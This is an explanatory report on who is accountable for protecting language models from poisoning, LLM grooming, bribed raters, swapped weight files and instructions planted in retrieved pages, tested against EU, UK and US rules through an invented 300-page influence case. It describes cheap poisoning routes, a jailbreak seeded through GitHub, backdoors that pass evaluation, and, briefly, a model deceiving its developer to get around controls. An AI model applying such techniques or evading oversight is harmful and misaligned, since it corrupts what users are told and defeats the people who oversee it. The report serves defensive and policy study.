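# Who Is Accountable for Protecting AI Models from Outside Influence

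## What outsiders can change in a model, and who handles it before it reaches users

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It learns how to behave from examples rather than from rules written out by its developer, the organisation that trains it and decides how it should behave. Most of the examples come from outsiders who publish web pages, post code, grade answers for pay or press a thumbs-up button in a chat window. Nearly all of them have no wish to manipulate the model, but a few do, and they can try without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

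Outside influence is a deliberate attempt to change a model by someone neither the developer nor the deployer has authorised. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product, a service or an office. Data suppliers collect, host, label, license or sell training material.

In an invented case, a foreign state hires a contractor, who publishes 300 lawful web pages favouring that state's side in a border dispute. An archive of the public web copies the pages, and a developer trains a model on the archive. A ministry in another country buys a briefing tool that runs on the model, and the tool's summaries of the dispute start to favour the foreign state. Nobody has broken into anything, and everyone except the contractor was doing their normal work.

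Real supply chains involve far more parties. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, searched public documents for their business relationships and identified about 9,700 organisations. The map is incomplete because private deals don't appear in public documents. It also shows that some firms have several roles. OpenAI, for example, runs a research lab, supplies models to other companies and deploys its own chatbot. Developer, deployer and data supplier are therefore roles, and one company can have different responsibilities in each.

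### From a web page to a product

Training starts with collecting data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company used more than ten trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. The sources included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as OpenAI's own crawler, partner organisations and private third-party datasets that the company does not name. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, including the code and data platforms GitHub and Hugging Face.

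At this stage, a site owner decides what to publish, the archive decides what to copy, and the developer decides what to keep. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) divides the supply side further into creators who make or label data, hosts who store it, and aggregators who define a collection. A host may not know that its pages are in a dataset. An outsider can get material into a dataset by publishing something or by editing a page that other people maintain.

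Developers filter the data they collect. OpenAI describes filters for quality, safety, personal information, illegal content and sites that persistently infringe copyright. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions deliberate manipulation. This omission is weak evidence about what either company does in private, because both were filling in the same European Union summary form, which has headings for copyright and illegal content but none for manipulation. Outsiders have little other evidence, and sometimes they lack even the form. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here!* assessed 39 of these summaries in August 2026 and counted another 20 as missing.

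In pre-training, the next stage, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model predicts the collected text well. The developer runs this stage alone, so an outsider can affect it only through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change the resulting model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this "spray and pray" in *AI Integrity*, because the attacker cannot know whether the material will survive filtering or have the intended effect. They report a case where it worked. In 2025 a security researcher with the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator put text in public GitHub repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

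Specialists disagree about how much weight to give such cases, and occasionally one document contains both views. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" in the opening summary but later describes attacks on deployed language models as "largely theoretical". The DeepSeek episode fits poorly with the second statement, though one episode cannot show how often outside material changes a working product.

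After pre-training, a model can continue any text but does not reliably answer questions. So the developer fine-tunes it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they prefer. Other AI models now do some of the rating and also write training examples. OpenAI used third-party models as well as its own for this, so a mistake or break-in at another company could in principle affect GPT-6 Astra.

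The developer writes the rating policy, but the raters often work for someone else. Anthropic finds workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and attack the model in tests, according to a company document reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' terms. *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that one such supplier, Surge AI, drew up a list of websites for gig workers to use or avoid while improving Claude's answers, and that the list sat in an open Google Drive folder until journalists noticed it. The supplier was responsible for a document that shaped the model's habits and left it where outsiders could read it, though that does not mean they could change it.

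Banerjee and Aarne argue that tampering with ratings or fine-tuning data usually requires an insider, because most of that data is private. They make an exception for user feedback. Anthropic may train on chats that users mark with its feedback buttons, and a coordinated group could prompt a model to give slanted answers and then give each one a thumbs-up.

The finished model is a very large file of weights. Some developers keep the file and sell access to it. Others let anyone download it, often through a hosting platform, and a deployer may then fine-tune it again. At this stage, an outsider can train a corrupted copy and put it where people expect the original.

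The deployer then builds a product around the model. Sheh and Geappen list the components of an example tool that summarises meetings: the base model, whatever went into fine-tuning it, the sources it retrieves, the system prompt and the surrounding software. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deployer writes and the user normally never sees. Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when the user asks a question. A retrieved page can affect an answer even if it was never in the training data, and Hershkovitz notes that this extends the exposure for as long as the product is in use.

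The contractor's 300 pages can therefore influence the briefing tool's answers at two points. The developer is in charge of the first, when it chooses training data. The second comes when an official asks the tool about the border and it searches sources that the ministry, or the firm that built the tool, has already chosen.

### What developers take for granted

No one can read ten trillion tokens of training data. Hershkovitz describes the training pipeline as a sequence of "trust dependencies", in which each stage relies on the one before it and carries its errors forward. Alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developer intends, depends on the same trust. That trust rests mainly on five assumptions, each of which can fail in an undramatic way.

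1. No adversary arranged the data. In the 300-page case this fails even if every page is accurate, because the number of pages makes one side's view look more widely held than it is.
2. Raters applied the stated policy. Suppose the policy tells them to prefer well-sourced answers, and a few of them take money to mark down any answer that criticises a certain company.
3. Acquired components are what they claim to be. A firm downloads a well-known model from a public platform, and someone has replaced the file under the same name.
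4. Instructions come from authorised people. A former employee of a deployer still has access to the system prompt and adds a line recommending a friend's business.
5. Retrieved text is evidence and not command. A travel assistant opens a hotel's web page, finds a sentence addressed to AI assistants telling them to rank that hotel first, and does so.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules for the last two. The company sets the boundaries, "developers" direct applications within them, and users direct the work within both, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's "developers" are the businesses that build on its models, so most are deployers in the sense used above. For retrieved material, the first version of the Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required that instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs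 "MUST be treated as information rather than instructions to follow".

That rule would not help the ministry, because the contractor's pages contain no commands. A model that treats them strictly as evidence will still weigh all 300 of them.

### Integrity, and why nobody can read it off the weights

Information security traditionally has three aims: keeping secrets from people who should not have them (confidentiality), keeping systems running when people need them (availability), and keeping systems free of tampering (integrity). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and knocking its data centre offline breaches availability. A model has integrity if nobody has altered its data, weights or instructions secretly or without authority. Banerjee and Aarne, who define model integrity similarly, think it is the neglected aim of the three. An outage costs revenue the same day, so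 companies already have reason to prevent outages, but they can go on selling a model that has been slightly tampered with.

*Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2025) uses "integrity" more broadly to include accuracy, completeness and quality, so even an accidental gap in the data is an integrity failure. That suits an engineer who wants a system to be right, but it is less suited to questions of blame because it groups honest errors with hostile acts. The narrower definition, however, fits the 300-page case badly. The contractor published openly and never touched the archive, and the developer chose to train on what the archive held, so it is debatable whether anyone altered anything "without authority".

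Even a clear breach is hard to see in a language model. In conventional software, rules are written as lines of code. If someone inserts a line that sends payments to the wrong account, a reviewer can read it, and the project's records will usually show who added it and when. In a language model, each training document shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, the effects of different documents combine in the same weights, and no particular weight stands for "favour this state in the border dispute". Banerjee and Aarne point out that security tools can flag a changed line of code, while poisoned data becomes part of what the model has learned.

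Two kinds of check are available, and both have gaps. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, exposes a swapped model because the codes no longer match. It can't detect that a developer trained its own model on slanted data, because the file is the one the developer meant to ship. The other check is to question the model and study its answers. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to catch a steady political lean fairly easily, provided someone thinks to ask about the right topic. It works much less well against a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, or a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed tendency to serve some person, company or state. Hershkovitz adds that a well-made attack doesn't change ordinary test scores, so a compromised model can pass its evaluation.

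### Four things people mean by responsibility

When something goes wrong, the question "Who was responsible?" can mean four things: whose task it was to prevent the problem, who had the power to prevent it, who has to explain what happened and to whom, or who has to pay. Accountability is mainly the duty to explain, backed by payment or some other penalty if the explanation is poor.

A baker who sells a bad loaf is responsible in all four ways, but in the ministry these responsibilities are split among different parties. An analyst has the task of checking briefings but no power over the model. The developer could filter the archive more strictly or retrain the model, but perhaps nobody ever gave it the task of looking for slanted coverage of one border. The minister has to explain the bad briefing to parliament. Who pays depends on contracts, which may cover outages in detail but not mention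 bias.

Sheh and Geappen see this as part of a general pattern in which end-users tend to be the most exposed to risk and liability, and the "least informed or empowered" to do anything about it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using a system may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. The supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, probably for commercial reasons; the supplier may have created the risk without noticing; or the risk may come from an interaction between two components and not exist until someone combines them. More disclosure would help only with the first, because in the other two cases there is no knowledge to pass on.

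### Many hands

In political theory, Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson thought the usual remedies of blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge individuals by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they could have acted otherwise.

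Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies those tests to common excuses, two of which closely fit the 300-page case. The archive might say that some other crawler would have copied the pages if it had not. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one party, it works for all the others, and then no one is responsible. The developer might say that no one could have known about 300 pages among billions. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and holds that an executive need not have foreseen the specific failure to be responsible, as long as failures of that kind were probable. The developer's excuse therefore depends largely on how likely a competent developer should have thought such campaigns were, which is a question of fact.

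He also concedes that the method has limits, because everyone's individual faults added together may still look small beside the harm. He proposes appointing named overseers in advance to watch how the organisation is built and get its defects fixed, so that next time people know whom to blame. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, and he admits that these conflict, because such knowledge tends to come from friends in the organisation.

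Others have since applied the problem of many hands to AI. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper and colleagues (2022) describe how designers, engineers, managers and researchers on a single machine-learning project each make choices that shape the final model. *What's my role?* (2024) adds contributors outside the project, such as organisations that gather training data, volunteers who work on open-source tools and companies that rent out computing power.

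Thompson's remedy works less well for a chain of organisations than for a single one. A government can appoint an overseer for its own departments, and a company can appoint one for its own staff. But the contractor, the archive, the developer and the ministry may be in four different countries and have no common superior. The contractor, the only one who meant to cause the slant, has no contract with any of the other three.

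## What current standards and laws ask of each party

Laws and standards can assign tasks to organisations that have no contract with one another and no common superior. Several now do this for AI security, but only some are binding, and few cover training data in detail.

### The European standard and its British original

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) gives the most detailed list of who should do what. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted it in December 2025. It builds on the UK government's January 2025 *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* and keeps its roles and thirteen principles almost word for word.

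Both documents are voluntary. They use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements apply only to organisations that have chosen to follow the document. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not make a standard law, though a ministry could bind a supplier to it by writing it into a contract.

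ETSI gives most of the work to three roles:

- A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system.
- A system operator, roughly the deployer, embeds or deploys a model or system in its own infrastructure, or does so for a client under contract.
- A data custodian controls "data permissions and the integrity of data" that a model or system needs, or sets the policies for using that data.

A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model and then runs it is both a developer and an operator. In the 300-page case, the ministry is a system operator. The archive is probably a data custodian, since ETSI mentions public databases as one source of custodians' data. The definition is loose, so the contractor might also qualify because it controls the integrity of its own 300 pages.

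ETSI assigns the supply-chain principle to all three roles, but none of the provisions under it mentions data custodians. Developers and operators must follow secure software supply-chain processes and re-run evaluations on released models they plan to use. An operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier existed, and share the justification with users. Custodians' main duty comes from a different principle, which makes all three roles responsible for checking and cleaning data as far as their access to it allows. ETSI does not specify what a check for manipulation would involve.

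Documentation is mainly the developer's job. ETSI warns that poisoned data from public sources will probably be discovered only after training, "if at all", so developers must record how they obtained public data, where it came from and how they used it. They should note at least the web address and the time of collection. If a journalist later exposed the contractor's campaign, a developer could use these records to check whether the 300 pages were in its training data, but the records would not have kept them out. Developers must also release checksums for model components and should log changes to system prompts.

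Developers must put every released model through a security assessment, and operators must test before deployment with the developer's support. Hiring independent testers is only recommended, as is checking that a model's outputs do not give operators or users "unintended influence over the system". That check covers influence by a model's customers but not by people who only publish material it may learn from.

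The two roles also share responsibility for monitoring. Operators must log what the system and its users do. They should also analyse the logs for signs of poisoning and watch for gradual changes in behaviour, but these are only recommendations, so the ministry could meet the requirement by storing logs without reading them.

Developers must supply security updates "where possible" and make contingency plans for cases where they can't. Operators should be able to restore a known good state, but if the slant was in the model from its first release, the ministry has no good state to restore.

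ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. The UK government's *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, which preceded the British code, also set aside wider issues such as safety. A security team following the standard would therefore look for intruders and altered files, and would probably see slanted summaries of a border dispute as an editorial problem for someone else. The UK government also expects its code not to cover firms that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them. That may exclude a platform where someone has uploaded a corrupted copy of a well-known model.

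### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 covers high-risk systems, meaning AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be able to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, they must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which is tampering with ready-made components used in training.

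The duty falls on the system's provider, the organisation that puts it on the market under its own name. The provider is often a company that bought its model from someone else and never saw the training data. A deployer that changes a system enough can also become its provider under Article 25.

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and slow national preparations. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

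The amendments also add to the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 security law for digital products. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions, regulators must treat it as satisfying the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This spares companies a duplicate assessment. Protection against poisoning in those products will also depend on how thoroughly assessors apply a law written for all kinds of hardware and software.

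Article 15 probably would not apply to the ministry's briefing tool, because summarising a territorial dispute for officials is not one of the listed uses. Different rules apply to the model underneath it. Articles 53 and 55 place duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the 2026 changes did not defer them.

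Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of its training content.

Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they belong to the most capable class. An annex to the Act requires the technical documentation to state where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and what the developer did to detect unsuitable sources. This is the closest Article 53 comes to covering manipulation. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public gets only the summary.

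The summary is instead meant to help people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers list the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of domains they scraped. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. In the 300-page case, the developer got the pages from an archive, so its summary would probably list the archive but not the contractor's site.

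A developer that fails to publish a summary of its model's training content can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer.

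Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". INNOQ's *Article 55*, a condensed version of the law, lists adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), mitigation of systemic risks, and incident reporting. The security duty is to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as worded in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The article does not mention poisoning. EU lawmakers therefore named that threat for the makers of high-risk products, who often buy their model ready-made, but left it to interpretation for the companies that choose the training data.

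### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary code in July 2025 to put such general terms into practice. Developers of the most capable models who sign the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise to give the AI Office a Model Report by launch. The report describes the training method and data, the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and its system prompt. It also states a security goal and explains how the company's protections meet it. Signatories update the report after serious incidents or near misses, and at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed.

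A statement of how the model should behave helps with integrity because investigators can compare the model's actual behaviour with it. The protections themselves have a narrower aim, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes as preventing unauthorised release, access or theft. An example company framework that the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) based on the Code has a similar emphasis. Its security measures protect the weights and guard against insiders, while it lists filtering of training data separately as a safety measure, along with staged access to the model.

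The Code includes something close to the named overseers that Thompson proposed. Signatories can comply by assigning oversight to a board committee, responsibility for the risks to executives such as the head of research, and monitoring to someone like a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products. But these people answer only for systemic risks, and a model's bias on one border dispute may not qualify.

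Signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has limited legal weight. The European Parliament and Council noted in the 2026 amendments that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so regulators do not have to assume that a signatory is complying. Developers may still use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on the Krisyotam wiki, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

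### American guidance and statutes

*AI Data Security* (2025) is the most specific American document on training data. The National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and counterparts from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its advice is voluntary and mainly for organisations that use AI systems, but it gives data suppliers far more to do than ETSI does.

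The agencies start with curators, who compile lists of web material for others to download. Domains on such a list can expire, and whoever buys one controls what later downloaders receive. The agencies estimate that controlling enough material for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. They advise curators to attach a checksum to every item, recheck the material periodically, remove or flag anything that has changed, and certify as best they can that a dataset was clean when they published it. Sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia, should make the timing of their public snapshots less predictable or review edits before accepting them, so that a snapshot is less likely to include a hostile edit.

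Developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) should certify that their training data contained no known compromised material, and buyers should consider demanding this in writing. The word "known" weakens this assurance, because a developer that never looked for the contractor's pages could honestly sign the certificate.

The agencies are most pessimistic about web crawls, because these have no trusted curator and no original version to compare with. They put the burden on the user of the data and recommend that an organisation without the resources to check a crawl should not use one. They suggest that organisations that do use one trust material only when it appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning more expensive, but it could backfire in the 300-page case. If the contractor spreads its pages over enough sites, the repeated material will pass the filter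 and be treated as corroborated.

The agencies' rule of thumb for monitoring has a similar weakness. They write that abrupt changes in performance point to an attack and slow ones to "data drift", the gradual decline in a model's performance as the world changes, so a slow attack would look like drift. They concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise filtering methods for foundation models and call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

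The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that provides a common vocabulary. The March 2025 edition covers poisoning, supply-chain attacks and instructions hidden in retrieved material, along with known countermeasures. It does not assign duties to any organisation. Standards also take time to adopt new editions. For example, the ETSI text of December 2025 still cites the 2023 edition.

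Congress has legislated for one AI customer, the Defense Department. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of its AI systems (section 1512) and to write a security framework for the AI it buys (section 1513). The framework must address data poisoning as a supply-chain risk. These requirements will reach contractors only through procurement rules and contracts, and they don't cover a civilian department that buys a briefing tool.

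California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, covers many more developers. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state has had to post a summary of its training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected them, and whether it cleaned or processed them. Like the EU summary, it has no heading for manipulation, so a developer could truthfully report that its cleaning consisted of removing duplicates and broken pages. xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

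### Duties by party

The table covers only the instruments described above. "Binding" means that a law already applies, and "later" means that a law will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028. "Voluntary" means that an organisation may decline, and "empty" means that no instrument gives that party the duty. Data suppliers have no binding duty in any column. The only legal duty in the table for deployers, monitoring high-risk systems under Article 26 of the AI Act, has not started yet.

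| Party | Prevent | Document | Test | Monitor | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Binding for the most capable models in the EU, without naming poisoning; otherwise voluntary | Binding in the EU and California | Binding for the most capable models in the EU; otherwise voluntary | Binding for serious incidents with the most capable models in the EU; otherwise voluntary | Binding for systemic risks in the EU; otherwise voluntary |
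| Provider of a high-risk system in the EU | Later, naming poisoning | Later | Later | Later | Later |
| Deployer | Voluntary: assess outside components | Voluntary: justify weak components | Voluntary: test before use | Later for high-risk systems; otherwise voluntary | Voluntary: recovery plan |
| Data supplier | Voluntary: checksums and certification (NSA) | Voluntary: inventory of data (ETSI) | Voluntary: check data before release | Voluntary: revisit listed material | Voluntary: remove or flag changed items |
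| Platform that only hosts models | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Government | Binding for the US Defense Department's own AI; otherwise empty | Empty | Empty | The EU's AI Office supervises developers' compliance; otherwise empty | Empty: the AI Office may order corrections but has no duty to |

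## Why influence without a break-in or unlawful content falls between the rules

If the ministry discovered the slant in its briefing tool, its lawyers would probably look beyond AI law to the older rules on hacking and propaganda. Hershkovitz explains why those rules fit data poisoning badly. A conventional cyber operation usually needs access to a protected system, and a conventional influence operation needs people to see persuasive content, but data poisoning needs neither. The attacker leaves material where a developer is likely to collect it, and the developer trains the model on it as part of routine work. Users see the model's answers but may never see the material.

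Most of the law developed in response to the older operations. Unauthorised access usually triggers the rules on hacking, while the rules on propaganda depend on who published something, where, and what they told people. Hershkovitz also points out that analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public sources, so an official who doubts a briefing and searches the web may find the contractor's pages and take them as confirmation.

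LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of material on the open web so that language models will learn or retrieve it. Danet (2025), in *LLM Grooming*, distinguishes this from classical data poisoning, which corrupts datasets that a developer has curated. The difference matters legally because a groomer adds pages to the web without altering anyone else's files.

### The 300 pages in full

In the 300-page case, the foreign state pays its contractor to make AI models more sympathetic to its claim to a border district. Over six months the contractor publishes 300 articles on a website it owns. The articles cite real treaties and quote real residents, but only those that favour the state. They contain no false statements, defamation, copied text or hidden commands. The site does not mention who pays for it, and neither the contractor nor its client is under sanctions.

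The archive copies the site, and the developer's quality filter keeps the articles because they are well written. Suppose that the model trained on them is powerful enough to fall under the strictest rules in California and the EU, since that is the case where the law is most likely to apply.

Suppose also that the campaign works. The developer's previous model called the district disputed in nine out of ten test briefings, while the new one describes the foreign state's claim as stronger in six out of ten. The slant remains when the ministry turns off web search, so it comes from the weights. A test model trained without the 300 pages does not have the slant. The ministry relies on the briefings and drops its objection to the foreign state's new border posts. Nobody is hurt or loses property. These figures are invented, and whether 300 pages could move a real model that far would have to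 be tested.

### Computer-crime law

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is best known for its offences of accessing a computer without authorisation and exceeding authorised access. Many courts used to apply these offences to anyone who broke a website's terms of service. The Supreme Court ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that misusing a site to which one has lawful access no longer violates the Act. The contractor has an even simpler defence because it accessed nobody's computer; the archive's crawler came to its website.

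One offence in the Act does not require access. It covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer, without authorisation, by knowingly causing the transmission of a "program, information, code, or command", according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), describes the damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Articles are information and a model is at least a system, so this offence might apply to the contractor.

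Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, discussed an experiment in which poisoned medical data changed the doses for a tenth of patients by 359%. They thought a real attack of this kind could "plausibly" be a violation, with the poisoned examples counting as the transmitted code. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) also treats poisoning as a violation on its face, but its analysis assumes an attacker who sends inputs directly to someone else's system.

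The contractor's route is less direct, and a prosecutor would have to prove every element beyond reasonable doubt. Intent would be easy to prove if investigators obtained the contract. Transmission is arguable because the contractor only put articles on its own server, though it did so in order for crawlers to copy them onto other people's computers.

Damage is the hardest element to prove. The archive holds a faithful copy of the site, and the weights are exactly what the developer's training run produced. The prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that slanted answers themselves impair the model's integrity. Siva Kumar and colleagues discuss this difficulty using Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the public's messages in 2016. They ask when innocuous inputs become malicious, and when the system is damaged, if it is open-ended and meant to learn from whatever people send it. A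 dosing model's answer can be compared with the correct dose, but the question of who owns the border district has no correct answer to compare against.

The prosecutor would also have to show that the contractor was not authorised to cause the damage. The developer never agreed to be manipulated, but it chose to train on whatever the archive held. Millions of site owners publish in the hope that crawlers will notice them, and it is hard to say at what point the contractor, unlike them, acted without authorisation.

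So the damage offence could cover the 300-page case, but only if a court read "damage" broadly. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) expected problems like this. Some of them had shown that a person could fool a driverless car's vision system into reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the group argued that such techniques may force courts and lawmakers to reconsider what hacking is.

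### Incident reporting

Duties to report cyber incidents usually start with a breach or an outage. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, lists a five-day deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach", such as a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights. In the 300-page case, the developer has had no breach, and the ministry's security team has no stolen login, altered file or crashed server to report.

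California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, has its own trigger. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
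- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

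The 300-page case meets none of these. Unauthorised modification comes closest, but the developer changed the weights itself, and nobody was hurt. The law also excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a similar form, and the contractor's arguments are. An official could submit the slanted briefings through the public reporting portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but they would not meet the definition.

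The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Under the wording quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, this is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

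Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) describes two separate reporting duties, one for providers of high-risk systems and another for developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The briefing tool isn't a high-risk system, so only the developer's duty could apply, but the harm doesn't meet the definition that triggers it. The best argument for including the harm would rest on fundamental rights, since the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). But a lawyer would still have to name an obligation that someone breached, and giving officials a one-sided view of a border does not obviously breach any.

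### Platforms, sanctions and foreign agents

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with manipulation more directly. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, the Act requires designated large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data and to assess every year systemic threats such as information manipulation and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It does not cover this case because the contractor's small website, the archive and the ministry's internal tool are not designated platforms. If the contractor also promoted its articles through fake accounts on a large social network, the network would have to consider that risk, but deleting the accounts would not remove the articles from the archive or the model.

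Sanctions on state media fail because the contractor is not on a sanctions list. A government could add it later, but the developer has already copied the articles.

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work inside the United States for a foreign government to register and disclose whom they work for. The contractor works abroad, so the Act does not cover it. Registration would not have stopped publication anyway. A notice at the foot of each page might warn a human reader, but a developer's cleaning software could remove it as repeated text before training. The Regulatory Review describes the Justice Department's use of the Act, along with economic-emergency and money-laundering laws, as "reactive, case-by-case enforcement".

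Free-speech law imposes no duty on anyone in the case, but it limits how a legislature can respond. The Regulatory Review notes that the US First Amendment broadly protects anonymous political speech and that courts are sceptical of disclosure rules that discourage it. A foreign contractor working abroad has a weak claim to that protection, but it is hard to write a law that covers the contractor without also covering a domestic campaign group that publishes 300 one-sided articles about a pipeline and also hopes AI models will pick them up. Because the First Amendment restrains only governments, a private developer can still leave either set of articles out of its training data.

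### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the case bring some of these rules into play, even when the effect on the ministry stays the same.

Suppose the contractor steals an archive employee's password and inserts the same 300 articles directly. Computer-crime law would apply with little dispute, because the contractor has entered someone else's computer and altered the data on it. Siva Kumar and colleagues think the law also covers an attacker who alters a model while someone is downloading it. In the archive case, the developer would still have no breach of its own to report. If the contractor had broken into the developer's systems instead, the EU's five-day deadline would probably apply. SB 53 would not apply even if the contractor had edited the weights, because nobody died or was injured.

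The case is less obvious if the contractor bribes a worker at a rating company to mark down any answer that criticises the foreign state. The worker has a valid login, so after *Van Buren* the access offences probably do not apply. The damage offence fits much better than it did for the website, because the worker sends dishonest ratings straight to the developer's system, against the developer's instructions. Prosecutors might add wire fraud, which Siva Kumar and colleagues expect to accompany such charges. The developer could also enforce its contract with the rating company.

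If a government has imposed sanctions on the contractor, the consequences depend largely on whether the developer paid for the articles. Sanctions commonly restrict payments and services to the listed organisation, so a developer that bought a licence to the articles could be in breach. If the developer copied them from a free archive, it is much less clear whether training on them or citing them breaks any rule.

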